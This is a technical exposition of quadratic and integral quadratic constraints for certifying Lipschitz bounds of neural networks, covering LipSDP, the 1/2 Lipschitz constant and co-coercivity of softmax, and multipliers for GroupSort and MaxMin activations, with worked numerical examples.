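# Quadratic constraints for attention, softmax and normalization layers

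## Quadratic constraints and the parts of a transformer

A quadratic constraint (QC) on a component is an inequality, quadratic in the component's input and output, that all of its input-output pairs satisfy. Control engineers use QCs to prove properties of systems that contain a part too difficult to analyse directly, such as a valve that saturates or a delay of unknown length. They replace the part with its inequality and prove the property for every component that satisfies the inequality, so the proof also covers the real system. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, used the same method to study optimization algorithms, where the difficult part is the gradient of an unknown function.

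Integral quadratic constraints grew out of 1960s stability theory. Vladimir Yakubovich used and named them in the 1970s, and *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1995) gave the method a general form in which a computer searches for the proof. Since 2019 researchers have applied the method to neural networks, where the parts that are hard to analyze are activation functions such as tanh or ReLU (which returns x for positive x and 0 otherwise). A layer applies these functions to each of its numbers separately. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, also has other kinds of parts that are hard to analyze. Some of them satisfy a useful quadratic constraint for every input, and others only while their inputs stay in a bounded region.

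### Four kinds of constraint

A sector bound keeps the graph of a function between two lines through the origin. For a scalar function φ with φ(0) = 0 and two slopes α ≤ β, the sector bound [α, β] is

(φ(x) − αx)(φ(x) − βx) ≤ 0 for all x.

The product is negative or zero exactly when φ(x) lies between αx and βx. Both tanh and ReLU satisfy the bound for the sector [0, 1], though not in the same way. Away from the origin tanh(x) lies strictly between 0 and x, while ReLU sits on the edge of the sector everywhere, because it always equals either 0 or x. Multiplying out the product and doubling it gives

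[x; φ(x)]ᵀ M [x; φ(x)] ≥ 0, with M = [−2αβ, α+β; α+β, −2],

where semicolons separate the rows. The other constraints below have the same shape, with a different matrix M or a different vector around it.

A slope restriction limits the line between any two points of the graph, not only the line from a point to the origin:

α ≤ (φ(x) − φ(y)) / (x − y) ≤ β for all x ≠ y.

Both tanh and ReLU have slope in [0, 1]. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) note in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* that a slope-restricted function that passes through the origin also satisfies the corresponding sector bound. The converse is false, since x·sin²(x) stays between 0 and x but has unbounded slope. The logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has slope in [0, 1/4] but satisfies no sector bound, because it equals 1/2 at x = 0.

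Even for tanh, the sector and slope constraints differ on a bounded region. For −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, the ratio tanh(x)/x is at least 0.48, so the sector narrows to [0.48, 1]. The slope of tanh at x = 2 is only 0.07, so the slope interval narrows only to [0.07, 1]. These bounds are local, meaning that they hold on a stated set of inputs, whereas a global bound holds for all inputs. For ReLU, restricting the input helps only if the input never changes sign, in which case ReLU is exactly linear. Otherwise the interval stays [0, 1].

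An incremental quadratic constraint is a quadratic constraint on differences. Take any two inputs x and y, and write δ = x − y and w = φ(x) − φ(y). The function satisfies the incremental constraint with matrix M if

[δ; w]ᵀ M [δ; w] ≥ 0 for every pair x, y.

Multiplying the slope restriction by δ² gives the incremental constraint with the same M as the sector bound. A sector bound leads to conclusions about one reference point, such as an equilibrium to which a system returns, while an incremental constraint leads to conclusions about any two inputs, such as a text and a slightly altered copy of it. The definition also covers functions from vectors to vectors, including those that mix their coordinates.

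A Lipschitz bound is a constraint of this type. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio of output change to input change, and a Lipschitz bound L is any proven upper limit on it, so that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. Squaring both sides gives L²‖δ‖² − ‖w‖² ≥ 0, which is the incremental constraint with M = [L²I, 0; 0, −I]. The property to be proved about a whole network therefore has the same form as the known facts about its parts. For tanh, the Lipschitz bound 1 is weaker than the condition that slopes lie in [0, 1], since it also admits functions with slope −1. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, a 2026 paper on neural networks in feedback loops, distinguishes the class with slopes in [−1, 1] from the class with slopes in [0, 1].

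An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) applies to whole signals. Feed a sequence v(0), v(1), … through φ and let w(k) = φ(v(k)). An IQC is a quadratic constraint that holds after summing over time, or integrating in continuous time, and its terms may mix present and past values by passing the signals through a linear filter first. One member of the family that Lessard and colleagues work out becomes, for tanh,

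Σₖ w(k)·[(v(k) − w(k)) − (v(k−1) − w(k−1))] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to any stopping time and the signals are zero before the start. Single terms can be negative. If the inputs are 2 and then 1, the terms are 1.00 and −0.61, and the running total stays positive at 0.39. The constraint holds because the same tanh acts at both moments, a fact that no constraint on one moment at a time can express. Control theorists call an IQC hard if the sum is nonnegative at every stopping time, and soft if only the infinite sum has to be.

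ReLU also satisfies this inequality, along with several that tanh does not. Its output is never negative and never below its input. In *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used these properties to construct a family of hard IQCs that contains the classical family for slopes in [0, 1]. They certified larger stability margins for ReLU feedback loops with the new family.

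An example from Megretski and Rantzer shows how much the choice of constraint matters. They study a feedback loop of a linear system, a gain k and a clipping function, which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and is flat beyond. Its slope, like that of tanh, lies in [0, 1]. With the pointwise sector constraint alone, they prove stability for gains up to about 8.12. A second, frequency-dependent constraint raises the limit to 8.90. With an IQC from the family that George Zames and Peter Falb found in the 1960s, they prove the loop stable for every positive gain, so the first two limits came only from what the earlier constraints left out about the clipping function.

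### Adding constraints into one matrix inequality

Suppose a vector z collects all the signals in a system, the known constraints are zᵀM₁z ≥ 0, …, zᵀMᵣz ≥ 0, and the claim to prove is zᵀSz ≤ 0. It is enough to find weights λ₁, …, λᵣ ≥ 0 such that

S + λ₁M₁ + … + λᵣMᵣ ⪯ 0,

where "⪯ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The sum of the weighted constraints is nonnegative, so zᵀSz can be at most zero. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure. The weights have to be nonnegative because a negative one would turn a known inequality around. Constraints that hold with equality are the exception, and Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas use this freedom for ReLU neurons whose input never changes sign.

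The matrix on the left is linear in the weights, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimizing a bound under an LMI is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. The weights, or the matrix that holds them, are called the multiplier. The resulting bound is a certificate, meaning that the true worst case provably cannot exceed it.

A loop with one number as its state is small enough to do by hand. Let

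x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.4 tanh(x),

where x⁺ is the next state. The claim is that any two runs of this loop approach each other by a factor of at least 0.9 per step. With δ for the distance between two states and w for the difference between their tanh values, the next distance is δ⁺ = 0.5δ + 0.4w, and the claim is (δ⁺)² − 0.81δ² ≤ 0. The slope restriction supplies 2δw − 2w² ≥ 0. Adding it with weight λ gives the LMI

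[−0.56, 0.2 + λ; 0.2 + λ, 0.16 − 2λ] ⪯ 0.

At λ = 0.36 the entries are −0.56, 0.56, 0.56 and −0.56, and the quadratic expression equals −0.56(δ − w)², which is never positive, so the claim holds. No other weight works, because the determinant condition reduces to (λ − 0.36)² ≤ 0. The rate cannot be improved by any proof, because the slope of the loop near x = 0 is exactly 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

The Lipschitz bound on tanh would have given 0.9 as well, by the triangle inequality. Flip one sign, to x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.4 tanh(x), and the two facts part ways. The Lipschitz bound still gives 0.9, because it allows for a function of slope −1 that would add to the linear term. The slope restriction with λ = 0.2 gives

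(δ⁺)² − 0.25δ² + 0.2(2δw − 2w²) = −0.24w² ≤ 0,

so the distance halves at every step. Most of what quadratic constraints gain over plain multiplication of Lipschitz bounds comes from cancellations like this one.

When no weights satisfy the LMI, the claim may still be true. According to Megretski and Rantzer, such a failure in their setting means that some bounded component satisfies all the listed constraints and destabilizes the loop. That component need not be the one in the real system, and adding constraints may rule it out.

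### The LipSDP theorem

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this recipe to feed-forward networks and named the result LipSDP. For one hidden layer the network is f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, with weight matrices W₀ and W₁, offsets b₀ and b₁, and an activation φ that acts on each coordinate with slope in [α, β]. Let T be a diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries, one for each hidden neuron. If some T and some ρ > 0 satisfy

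[−2αβ W₀ᵀTW₀ − ρI, (α+β)W₀ᵀT; (α+β)TW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁] ⪯ 0,

then √ρ is a Lipschitz bound for f.

To prove this, we multiply the matrix from both sides by the vector that stacks the input difference δ and the difference w of the hidden activations. The terms with T are a sum of the neurons' slope restrictions, each with its own weight, so they are nonnegative. The remaining terms, ‖W₁w‖² − ρ‖δ‖², must therefore be at most zero, where W₁w is the change in the output. Both unknowns, ρ and T, enter linearly, so a solver can search for the smallest ρ.

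A network with two tanh neurons shows the theorem at work, and also why T has to be diagonal. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, chose

f(x) = −tanh(−x − 1) + tanh(−x + 1) − 0.5,

which imitates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gives the bound 2. In the theorem, T = I and ρ = 1 turn the condition into a 3×3 matrix whose nine entries are all −1. Its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0, so the certified bound is 1. That is also the best that slopes in [0, 1] allow, because the derivative of f is the difference between two such slopes.

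The 2019 paper allowed more general matrices T, with off-diagonal entries that couple pairs of neurons, and recommended them as the most accurate version. On this network, choosing T = [1, −1; −1, 1] makes the product TW₀ vanish and leaves −T in the lower right corner, so the condition holds for every ρ > 0. This would falsely certify that a copy of the cosine is practically constant. Pauli and colleagues traced the error to the lemma beneath the theorem and also refuted it with two ReLU neurons. For their inputs (0, 1) and (−1.5, 0), the supposedly nonnegative expression equals −3 (the paper prints −2, which also refutes the lemma).

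This happens because the two neurons operate at different points on the curve. Between the two inputs, the first neuron has slope 0 and the second has slope 1, so their maps from input change to output change are different functions. The faulty proof treated them as the same function. A slope restriction compares one neuron with itself at two inputs, and each comparison can only have its own weight, a diagonal entry of T. Coupled weights remain valid in non-incremental constraints, where all neurons share one function.

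Later papers kept the diagonal version, but it is slow to compute. In the 2019 experiments, it took about 12 minutes for a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, and a version with only one weight per layer took about 8 minutes. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, from 2025, still reports severe scaling problems for deep and wide networks, although splitting the condition into smaller ones for each layer helps.

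The same slope restriction can also shape a network in advance, with no solver involved. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, consider the residual layer h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹φ(Wᵀx + b), where T is diagonal and WᵀW ⪯ T. Residual means that the layer adds its result to its own input. Expanding the square and using WᵀW ⪯ T gives

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² ≤ ‖δ‖² − 4·Σᵢ wᵢ((Wᵀδ)ᵢ − wᵢ)/Tᵢᵢ.

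The slope restriction makes every term of the sum nonnegative, so the layer has Lipschitz bound 1. The proof depends on the minus sign and on W appearing twice, once transposed. Transformers also have residual connections, but the term added in them lacks this structure.

### One transformer block

A transformer reads a text as a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a vector xᵢ with d coordinates. The number n is called the context length. The network passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, each with two halves. The first half, attention, updates each token's vector using information from the other tokens. The second half is a small network that processes each token separately. The table gives the equations of a pre-norm block, which normalizes the vectors before each half. Matrices named W hold learned weights.

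| Step | Equation | Type of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | uᵢ = xᵢ / rms(xᵢ) | **normalization** |
| Attention scores | sᵢⱼ = (W_Q uᵢ)ᵀ(W_K uⱼ) / √d_k | **product of two signals** |
| Softmax | pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ) | **softmax** |
| Value averaging | aᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ W_V uⱼ | **product of two signals** |
| Residual addition | yᵢ = xᵢ + W_O aᵢ | linear |
| Normalization | zᵢ = yᵢ / rms(yᵢ) | **normalization** |
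| Gated unit | gᵢ = W₃(φ(W₁zᵢ) ⊙ W₂zᵢ) | φ elementwise, ⊙ **product of two signals** |
| Residual addition | xᵢ⁺ = yᵢ + gᵢ | linear |

The root-mean-square size of a vector, written rms, is √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d). RMSNorm divides a vector by its rms, and in practice also adds a small constant under the root and rescales the result with learned factors. LayerNorm, the older variant, subtracts the mean of the coordinates first. The vectors W_Q uᵢ, W_K uᵢ and W_V uᵢ are the query, key and value of token i, and d_k is the length of a query. Softmax turns the scores of one token into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. A language model that generates text lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Real blocks run several attention heads in parallel. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

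The linear steps need no constraint, because their matrices enter the LMI directly. The elementwise theory also covers the function φ inside the gated unit. In SwiGLU, a common gated unit, φ(t) is t times the sigmoid of t, and its slope stays between about −0.1 and 1.1. The negative slopes are allowed because a slope restriction can use any finite interval. The LipSDP theorem does not apply to the three operations in bold, because they are not elementwise slope-restricted functions.

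Products are the most frequent, with three in every block. The product qk of two scalars changes at rate k as q varies, and k can be arbitrarily large, so no finite slope interval covers all inputs. *Successive convex optimization for transformer encoder model predictive control*, a 2026 paper on controllers that contain a transformer, splits attention at the same points, into the query-key product, the softmax and the product with the values. It rewrites each query-key product as a difference of two convex quadratic functions, using the identity xᵀy = ¼‖x + y‖² − ¼‖x − y‖².

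Each output coordinate of a normalization layer depends on the whole input vector. The layer is difficult to handle only near the zero vector, where a tiny change in the input can flip the output to the opposite side. For example, with d = 1 and no added constant, x/rms(x) is the sign of x, which jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0.

Softmax is the easiest of the three to handle. Every output depends on all the scores in its row, so the constraint cannot give each coordinate its own weight. But softmax is the gradient of a convex function, and Fazlyab and colleagues noted in the LipSDP paper that it satisfies the incremental constraint for the interval [0, 1] with one common weight. They took 1 as its Lipschitz constant, but *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the true value is 1/2.

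## Softmax as the gradient of log-sum-exp

With an added factor β on the scores, the softmax weights for a row of n attention scores s = (s₁, …, sₙ) are

pᵢ = exp(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ).

The number β > 0 is the inverse temperature. As β grows, the weights concentrate on the highest score, and as β approaches 0, they all approach 1/n. In the transformer block above, β is 1 because the scores already include the division by √d_k. If the raw query-key products are treated as the scores instead, β is 1/√d_k.

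The constant 1/2 and the quadratic constraint on softmax both come from one scalar function, log-sum-exp:

lse(s) = (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ).

Log-sum-exp, (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ), is a smooth substitute for the maximum and exceeds the largest score by at most log(n)/β. When we differentiate it with respect to sᵢ, the β from the exponent cancels the 1/β in front, which leaves exp(βsᵢ) divided by the sum, or pᵢ. So softmax is the gradient of log-sum-exp. This fact is old, but Gao and Pavel (2017) found in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* that the literature rarely mentioned it.

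### The Jacobian is a covariance matrix

Differentiating once more gives the Jacobian of softmax, the matrix of all derivatives ∂pᵢ/∂sⱼ:

J = β(diag(p) − ppᵀ),

where diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A weight responds to its own score at the rate βpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It responds to another key's score at the rate −βpᵢpⱼ, so raising one score takes weight from the other keys in proportion to what they have. For β = 1 and p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2),

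J = [0.25, −0.15, −0.10; −0.15, 0.21, −0.06; −0.10, −0.06, 0.16].

Every row and every column sums to zero.

The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is also a covariance. Draw one key at random, key i with probability pᵢ, and record the draw as a vector with a 1 at the drawn key and 0 elsewhere. The mean of this vector is p and its covariance matrix is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Böhning (1992), in *Multinomial Logistic Regression Algorithm*, starts from this description to fit statistical models that predict one of several categories. For any vector v,

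vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)²,

which is the variance of the number vᵢ attached to the drawn key. A variance is never negative, so J has no negative eigenvalue and log-sum-exp is convex. The variance is zero only if all the vᵢ are equal, because every key has positive weight. The only way to move the scores without moving the weights is therefore to shift all scores by the same amount.

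### Why the Lipschitz constant is 1/2

The largest eigenvalue of J is β times the largest variance that a unit vector v can produce. A quantity that stays between a and b has variance at most (b − a)²/4, because the variance is at most the mean squared distance from the midpoint, which is never more than (b − a)/2 away. Here a and b are the smallest and largest coordinates of v, so (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2. The variance is therefore at most 1/2, and no eigenvalue of J exceeds β/2. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves this bound using the same variance.

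To pass from derivatives to differences, take two rows of scores that differ by δ, and let w be the difference between their weights. Then w = Aδ, where A is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line between the two rows. An average of symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and β/2 is again such a matrix, so

‖w‖ ≤ (β/2)‖δ‖.

No constant smaller than β/2 works, because two keys with equal scores give J = β[1/4, −1/4; −1/4, 1/4], whose larger eigenvalue is β/2. With more keys, the norm of J approaches β/2 as two equal scores rise far above the rest, but never reaches it because the other weights are always positive.

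Gao and Pavel proved the weaker constant β. In the variance formula they dropped the squared mean, (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)², and bounded the rest by Σᵢ vᵢ², which doubles the constant. Pravin Nair's *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* lists nine papers that used the constant 1 for standard softmax, including Gao and Pavel's, and another that used 1/4. Since p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4, the constant 1/4 bounds only how fast one weight responds to its own score.

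Statisticians had the sharp constant in another form decades earlier. Böhning credits a 1988 paper that he wrote with Bruce Lindsay with an inequality equivalent to

diag(p) − ppᵀ ⪯ ½(I − 11ᵀ/n),

where 11ᵀ is the n×n matrix of ones.

The right side has eigenvalues 1/2 and 0, so the Euclidean constant is 1/2. Böhning wanted to reduce the computation in Newton's method, which needs a new matrix of second derivatives at every step. A fixed bound can replace all of these matrices. With six categories and ten input variables, one inversion of a 10×10 matrix replaces repeated inversions of 50×50 matrices. *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) refines the bound for the case where only k of the scores change. In that block, n can be replaced by k + 1, and for k = 1 the bound equals the 1/4 above.

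In 2025, Nair extended the bound to every ℓp norm. These norms range from the sum of absolute values (p = 1) through Euclidean length (p = 2) to the largest absolute value (p = ∞). For β = 1, the absolute values in row i of J add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. This proves the bound for p = 1 and p = ∞, and an interpolation inequality gives it for the norms in between. At p = 1 and p = ∞, softmax attains the bound of 1/2 whenever one weight equals 1/2, for example at the scores (ln(n − 1), 0, …, 0).

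Nair also measured the constant on trained models. He ran 100 prompts from each of the question sets HellaSwag and PIQA through GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and added small random perturbations to the attention scores just before softmax. The largest ratio of weight change to score change on PIQA was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, and no ratio exceeded 0.5. Near-ties between two leading keys therefore occur in ordinary text, and a smaller constant would be wrong for these models too. These figures are maxima over all layers, heads and tokens, so they give little information about a typical row. On a separate control task with two actions and β = 4, he measured 1.9996 against the limit of 2.

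### From the Lipschitz bound to co-coercivity

A Lipschitz bound limits the size of w but not its direction. For softmax the direction is limited too, because J is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalue. With w = Aδ and the eigenvalues of A between 0 and β/2,

‖w‖² = δᵀA²δ ≤ (β/2) δᵀAδ = (β/2)⟨δ, w⟩,

where ⟨δ, w⟩ is the inner product of score change and weight change. Rearranged,

⟨δ, w⟩ ≥ (2/β)‖w‖².

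A map with this property is co-coercive. This follows from the Baillon–Haddad theorem of 1977, by which the gradient of a convex function is co-coercive with constant 1/L if it has Lipschitz constant L. Bauschke and Combettes (2009) give several short proofs in *The Baillon-Haddad Theorem Revisited*. Convexity is essential, since the map x ↦ −x has Lipschitz constant 1 but the inner product of its input change and output change is negative.

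Gao and Pavel applied the theorem to softmax with their constant β and obtained 1/β instead of 2/β. *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* (2018) obtains the same property for β = 1 by writing softmax as a proximity operator, which maps x to the y that minimizes φ(y) + ½‖x − y‖² for some convex function φ.

As a numerical check, set β = 1 and let two scores move from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.881, 0.119), so w = (0.381, −0.381). The inner product of w with the score change is 0.762, which is above the lower bound 2‖w‖² = 0.580. The older constant gives a lower bound of 0.290. If the scores move to (c, −c) with c > 0, the inequality reduces to c ≥ tanh(c), which approaches equality as c goes to zero.

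In the matrix form of the previous section, the constraint is

[δ; w]ᵀ [0, I; I, −(4/β)I] [δ; w] ≥ 0.

For β = 1, this is the constraint for a slope restricted to [0, 1/2], which is half as long as the interval [0, 1] that Fazlyab and colleagues used. It has a single weight λ ≥ 0 for the whole row, whereas an elementwise activation has one per neuron. Separate weights for each key would be invalid, because when one score stays fixed and another rises, the key with the fixed score has δ₁ = 0 and w₁ < 0, so its term, 2δ₁w₁ − 4w₁², is negative. Constraints can also link several rows, because every row passes through the same function.

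An example from Gao and Pavel shows what the direction is worth in a feedback loop. A player of rock-paper-scissors keeps a score for each move and chooses moves with softmax probabilities. The scores follow ż = Mp − z, where M is the payoff matrix and ż the rate of change of z. Let δ and w now be the distances of scores and weights from their equilibrium values z* and p*, and consider

V = lse(z) − lse(z*) − ⟨p*, z − z*⟩,

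which is never negative because log-sum-exp is convex. Its rate of change is wᵀMw − ⟨δ, w⟩. The first term is zero, since one player's gain in this game is the other's loss, and co-coercivity makes the second at most −(2/β)‖w‖². V falls until the weights reach 1/3 each, for every β. An argument from Lipschitz bounds alone multiplies the gains around the loop, β/2 for softmax and √3 for M, and needs a product below 1. It stops working at β ≈ 1.15.

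### Weights that sum to one

The inequality leaves out two facts about softmax. The weights always sum to 1, so their changes wᵢ satisfy Σᵢ wᵢ = 0. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the weights.

Leaving them out can make the bounds loose. If all scores in a row of 100 keys rise by 1, the weights do not change. The score change has Euclidean length 10, so the Lipschitz bound with β = 1 allows a weight change of length 5, although no two weight vectors are farther apart than √2. Co-coercivity alone is no better, since it permits every weight to rise by 0.5.

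The equality Σᵢ wᵢ = 0 fixes both omissions. If every entry of δ equals c, then ⟨δ, w⟩ = c·Σᵢ wᵢ = 0, and co-coercivity gives w = 0. Multiplying the equality by any linear expression in δ and w makes it quadratic, as the LMI requires. The product is always zero, so its weight can have either sign, which gives the solver more free variables while keeping the LMI valid.

### The number of keys and the range of the score change

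These proofs do not depend on n. The variance of a quantity is limited by the spread of its values, however many there are, and the worst case involves only two keys. But the Euclidean length of δ can grow with n. If each of 1,000 scores moves by up to 0.1, the length of δ can reach 3.16. The bound on ‖w‖ is then 1.58, which is useless because ‖w‖ can never exceed √2.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, measures the score change by its range instead, the largest entry of δ minus the smallest. For β = 1 the bound is

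Σᵢ |wᵢ| ≤ ½ (maxᵢ δᵢ − minᵢ δᵢ).

A common shift has range zero, so the bound handles it correctly without an extra equality. The proof again interprets the Jacobian in terms of a random key. Entry i of Jv is pᵢ(vᵢ − m), where m is the weighted mean of v, so the absolute values of the entries sum to the mean absolute deviation of v. Deviations above and below the mean contribute equally to this sum. Let the largest entry of v be m + a and the smallest m − b, and let t be the total weight of the keys above the mean. Each of the two contributions is at most ta and at most (1 − t)b, so it is at most ab/(a + b). The sum is therefore at most 2ab/(a + b), which is at most (a + b)/2, half the range of v.

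In the example with 1,000 keys, the range is at most 0.2, so the absolute weight changes add up to at most 0.1. The range bound also implies the Euclidean bound ‖w‖ ≤ ½‖δ‖, because the entries of w sum to zero, which makes ‖w‖ at most Σᵢ |wᵢ|/√2, and the range of δ is at most √2‖δ‖.

The range bound is not quadratic in δ and w, so an LMI cannot use it directly. But if the range of δ stays below a known number r, the bound implies ‖w‖² ≤ r²/8, a quadratic constraint with a constant term, which an LMI can use. This constraint limits how far the weights move, while the co-coercive constraint still restricts the direction in which they move.

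### Saturation

When one score is far ahead of the others, softmax saturates and its weights hardly change. Changing two scores from (5, −5) to (6, −6) raises the first weight by only 0.00004. The global constraint depends only on the score change, here δ = (1, −1), so it still allows a rise of 0.5. A bound that depends only on δ can't be much smaller, because the same change near a tie can raise the weight by almost 0.5. The bound also grows without limit as δ grows, and for δ = (10, −10) it allows a weight to rise by 5, although no weight can exceed 1.

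How much a global constant gives away depends on the weights themselves. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that for β = 1 the largest eigenvalue of J is at most

p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. For the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) this gives 0.40, and the true value is 0.39. The expression reaches 1/2 only at a tie between two keys that share all the weight. It is close to zero for a row that puts nearly everything on one key, and also for a row that spreads its weight evenly over many. On attention rows from a large vision transformer, the formula was off by 3.5% on average, against 85% for the simpler bound 2p₁(1 − p₁).

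A certificate can use these smaller values if it has bounds on the scores. On a convex set of scores where no eigenvalue of J exceeds L, the averaging argument above still gives ⟨δ, w⟩ ≥ (1/L)‖w‖². Bauschke and Combettes prove this local version of the theorem for any convex function with continuous second derivatives on an open convex set. For example, if one of 100 keys always outscores every other by at least 10, the weights on the other keys total at most 0.0045, L is also about 0.0045, and the factor in front of ‖w‖² rises from 2 to about 222. The constant can also be small when the weights are spread evenly. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) uses exp(r)/n for rows whose n scores lie within r of each other, which is 0.007 for r = 2 and 1,000 keys and shrinks as keys are added.

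Guarantees that one key stays ahead are rare in at least one trained model. Ataei perturbed the input tokens of GPT-2 small's attention heads by 0.1% to 2% of each token's length and could give this guarantee in only two of 6,480 cases. His own certificates avoid this limitation by keeping the exponential function itself in the optimization problem, through a constraint set called the exponential cone.

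## Multipliers for functions of a whole vector

LipSDP has one free weight for each neuron, so it can emphasize the slope restrictions that matter most for the output. The co-coercive inequality for softmax, ⟨δ, w⟩ ≥ (2/β)‖w‖², has a single weight λ for a whole row of scores, so the scores in a row cannot be weighted separately.

### One weight per softmax row

Two keys are enough to show why the weights within a row have to be equal. Set β = 1, give the keys multiplier weights λ₁ and λ₂, and test whether

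λ₁w₁(δ₁ − 2w₁) + λ₂w₂(δ₂ − 2w₂) ≥ 0

holds for every score change δ. If the scores move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the attention weights change by w = (0.231, −0.231). The two terms, before multiplication by λ₁ and λ₂, are 0.1243 and −0.1068. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 the sum is 0.0175, but with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2 it is −0.0893.

A weaker constant in front of ‖w‖² would not make the inequality hold. Raising both final scores by a further 10 leaves the attention weights unchanged, and the sum stays at 0.0175 with equal multiplier weights but drops to −2.40 with λ₂ = 2. In general, a common shift by c adds c·w₁(λ₁ − λ₂) to the sum, which can be arbitrarily negative unless λ₁ = λ₂.

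Off-diagonal entries within the row do not help either. Suppose T is a symmetric matrix and 2δᵀTw − 4wᵀTw ≥ 0 for every score change δ. Near a tie between keys i and j that share almost all the weight, small score changes move the attention weights almost exactly along eᵢ − eⱼ, where eᵢ has a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere. If T(eᵢ − eⱼ) were not a multiple of eᵢ − eⱼ, the expression would be negative for a score change with a small part along eᵢ − eⱼ and a large part opposite to the component of T(eᵢ − eⱼ) perpendicular to eᵢ − eⱼ. So every difference eᵢ − eⱼ is an eigenvector of T, and T must have the form λI + γ11ᵀ. The γ11ᵀ term contributes nothing because the entries of w sum to zero.

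The solver does get free variables from that zero sum. For one row, the constraint with all of them included is

[δ; w]ᵀ [0, λI + a1ᵀ; λI + 1aᵀ, −(4/β)λI + b1ᵀ + 1bᵀ] [δ; w] ≥ 0,

where λ ≥ 0 and the vectors a and b are arbitrary.

### Activations that act on groups of neurons

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens et al., 2024) combines an inequality with a sum equality in the same way for three other functions that mix their inputs. GroupSort splits the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the numbers within each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two, so it returns the larger and the smaller number of each pair. The Householder activation, which has a unit vector v as a parameter, leaves x unchanged if vᵀx > 0 and otherwise reflects it to (I − 2vvᵀ)x. For v = (1, −1)/√2, it is MaxMin. Designers of networks with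 small Lipschitz constants use these activations because they preserve the length of gradients.

Sorting is less well behaved than softmax, because its output can move against its input. MaxMin maps (0, 5) to (5, 0) and (1, 4) to (4, 1), so the input change (−1, 1) produces the output change (1, −1), and co-coercivity fails. Two properties remain. Sorting preserves the sum of a group, and it has Lipschitz constant 1, because sorting two vectors keeps their lengths and can only increase their inner product. For one group, Pauli and colleagues put both properties into the constraint

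[δ; w]ᵀ [T − 2S, P + S; P + S, −T − 2P] [δ; w] ≥ 0,

with T = λI + γ11ᵀ, P = ν11ᵀ and S = τ11ᵀ. Here λ has to be nonnegative, while γ, ν and τ can have either sign. The changes δ and w have the same sum, so the terms with γ, ν and τ cancel and leave λ(‖δ‖² − ‖w‖²), which the Lipschitz constant makes nonnegative. A layer with many groups has separate numbers for each group. For the Householder activation, I − vvᵀ replaces 11ᵀ, because the reflection changes only the component along v.

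Pauli and colleagues found that setting S = P = 0 did not change the bounds in their tests. For a network W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, the certificate then reduces to two conditions, W₀ᵀTW₀ ⪯ ρI and W₁ᵀW₁ ⪯ T, and √ρ is the Lipschitz bound. A small example shows how γ can tighten this bound. Suppose the network maps a number x to the pair (x, −x), applies MaxMin and adds the two outputs, so the result is always 0. If the proof uses only the Lipschitz constant of MaxMin, then T = λI, the second condition requires λ ≥ 2, and the bound is 2, the same as the product of the two matrix norms. With λ = 0 and γ = 1, T is 11ᵀ and W₀ᵀTW₀ is zero, so the conditions hold for every positive ρ, which proves that the network is constant.

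MaxMin can also be written with ReLU, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so LipSDP applies to it. The best bound obtained this way is √2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The table compares the bounds for MaxMin networks with 64 units per layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The sampled column gives the largest gradient norm among 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on the true constant.

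| Layers | Sampled | Group constraints | ReLU rewriting | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 74 | 74 | 84 |
| 5 | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8 | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
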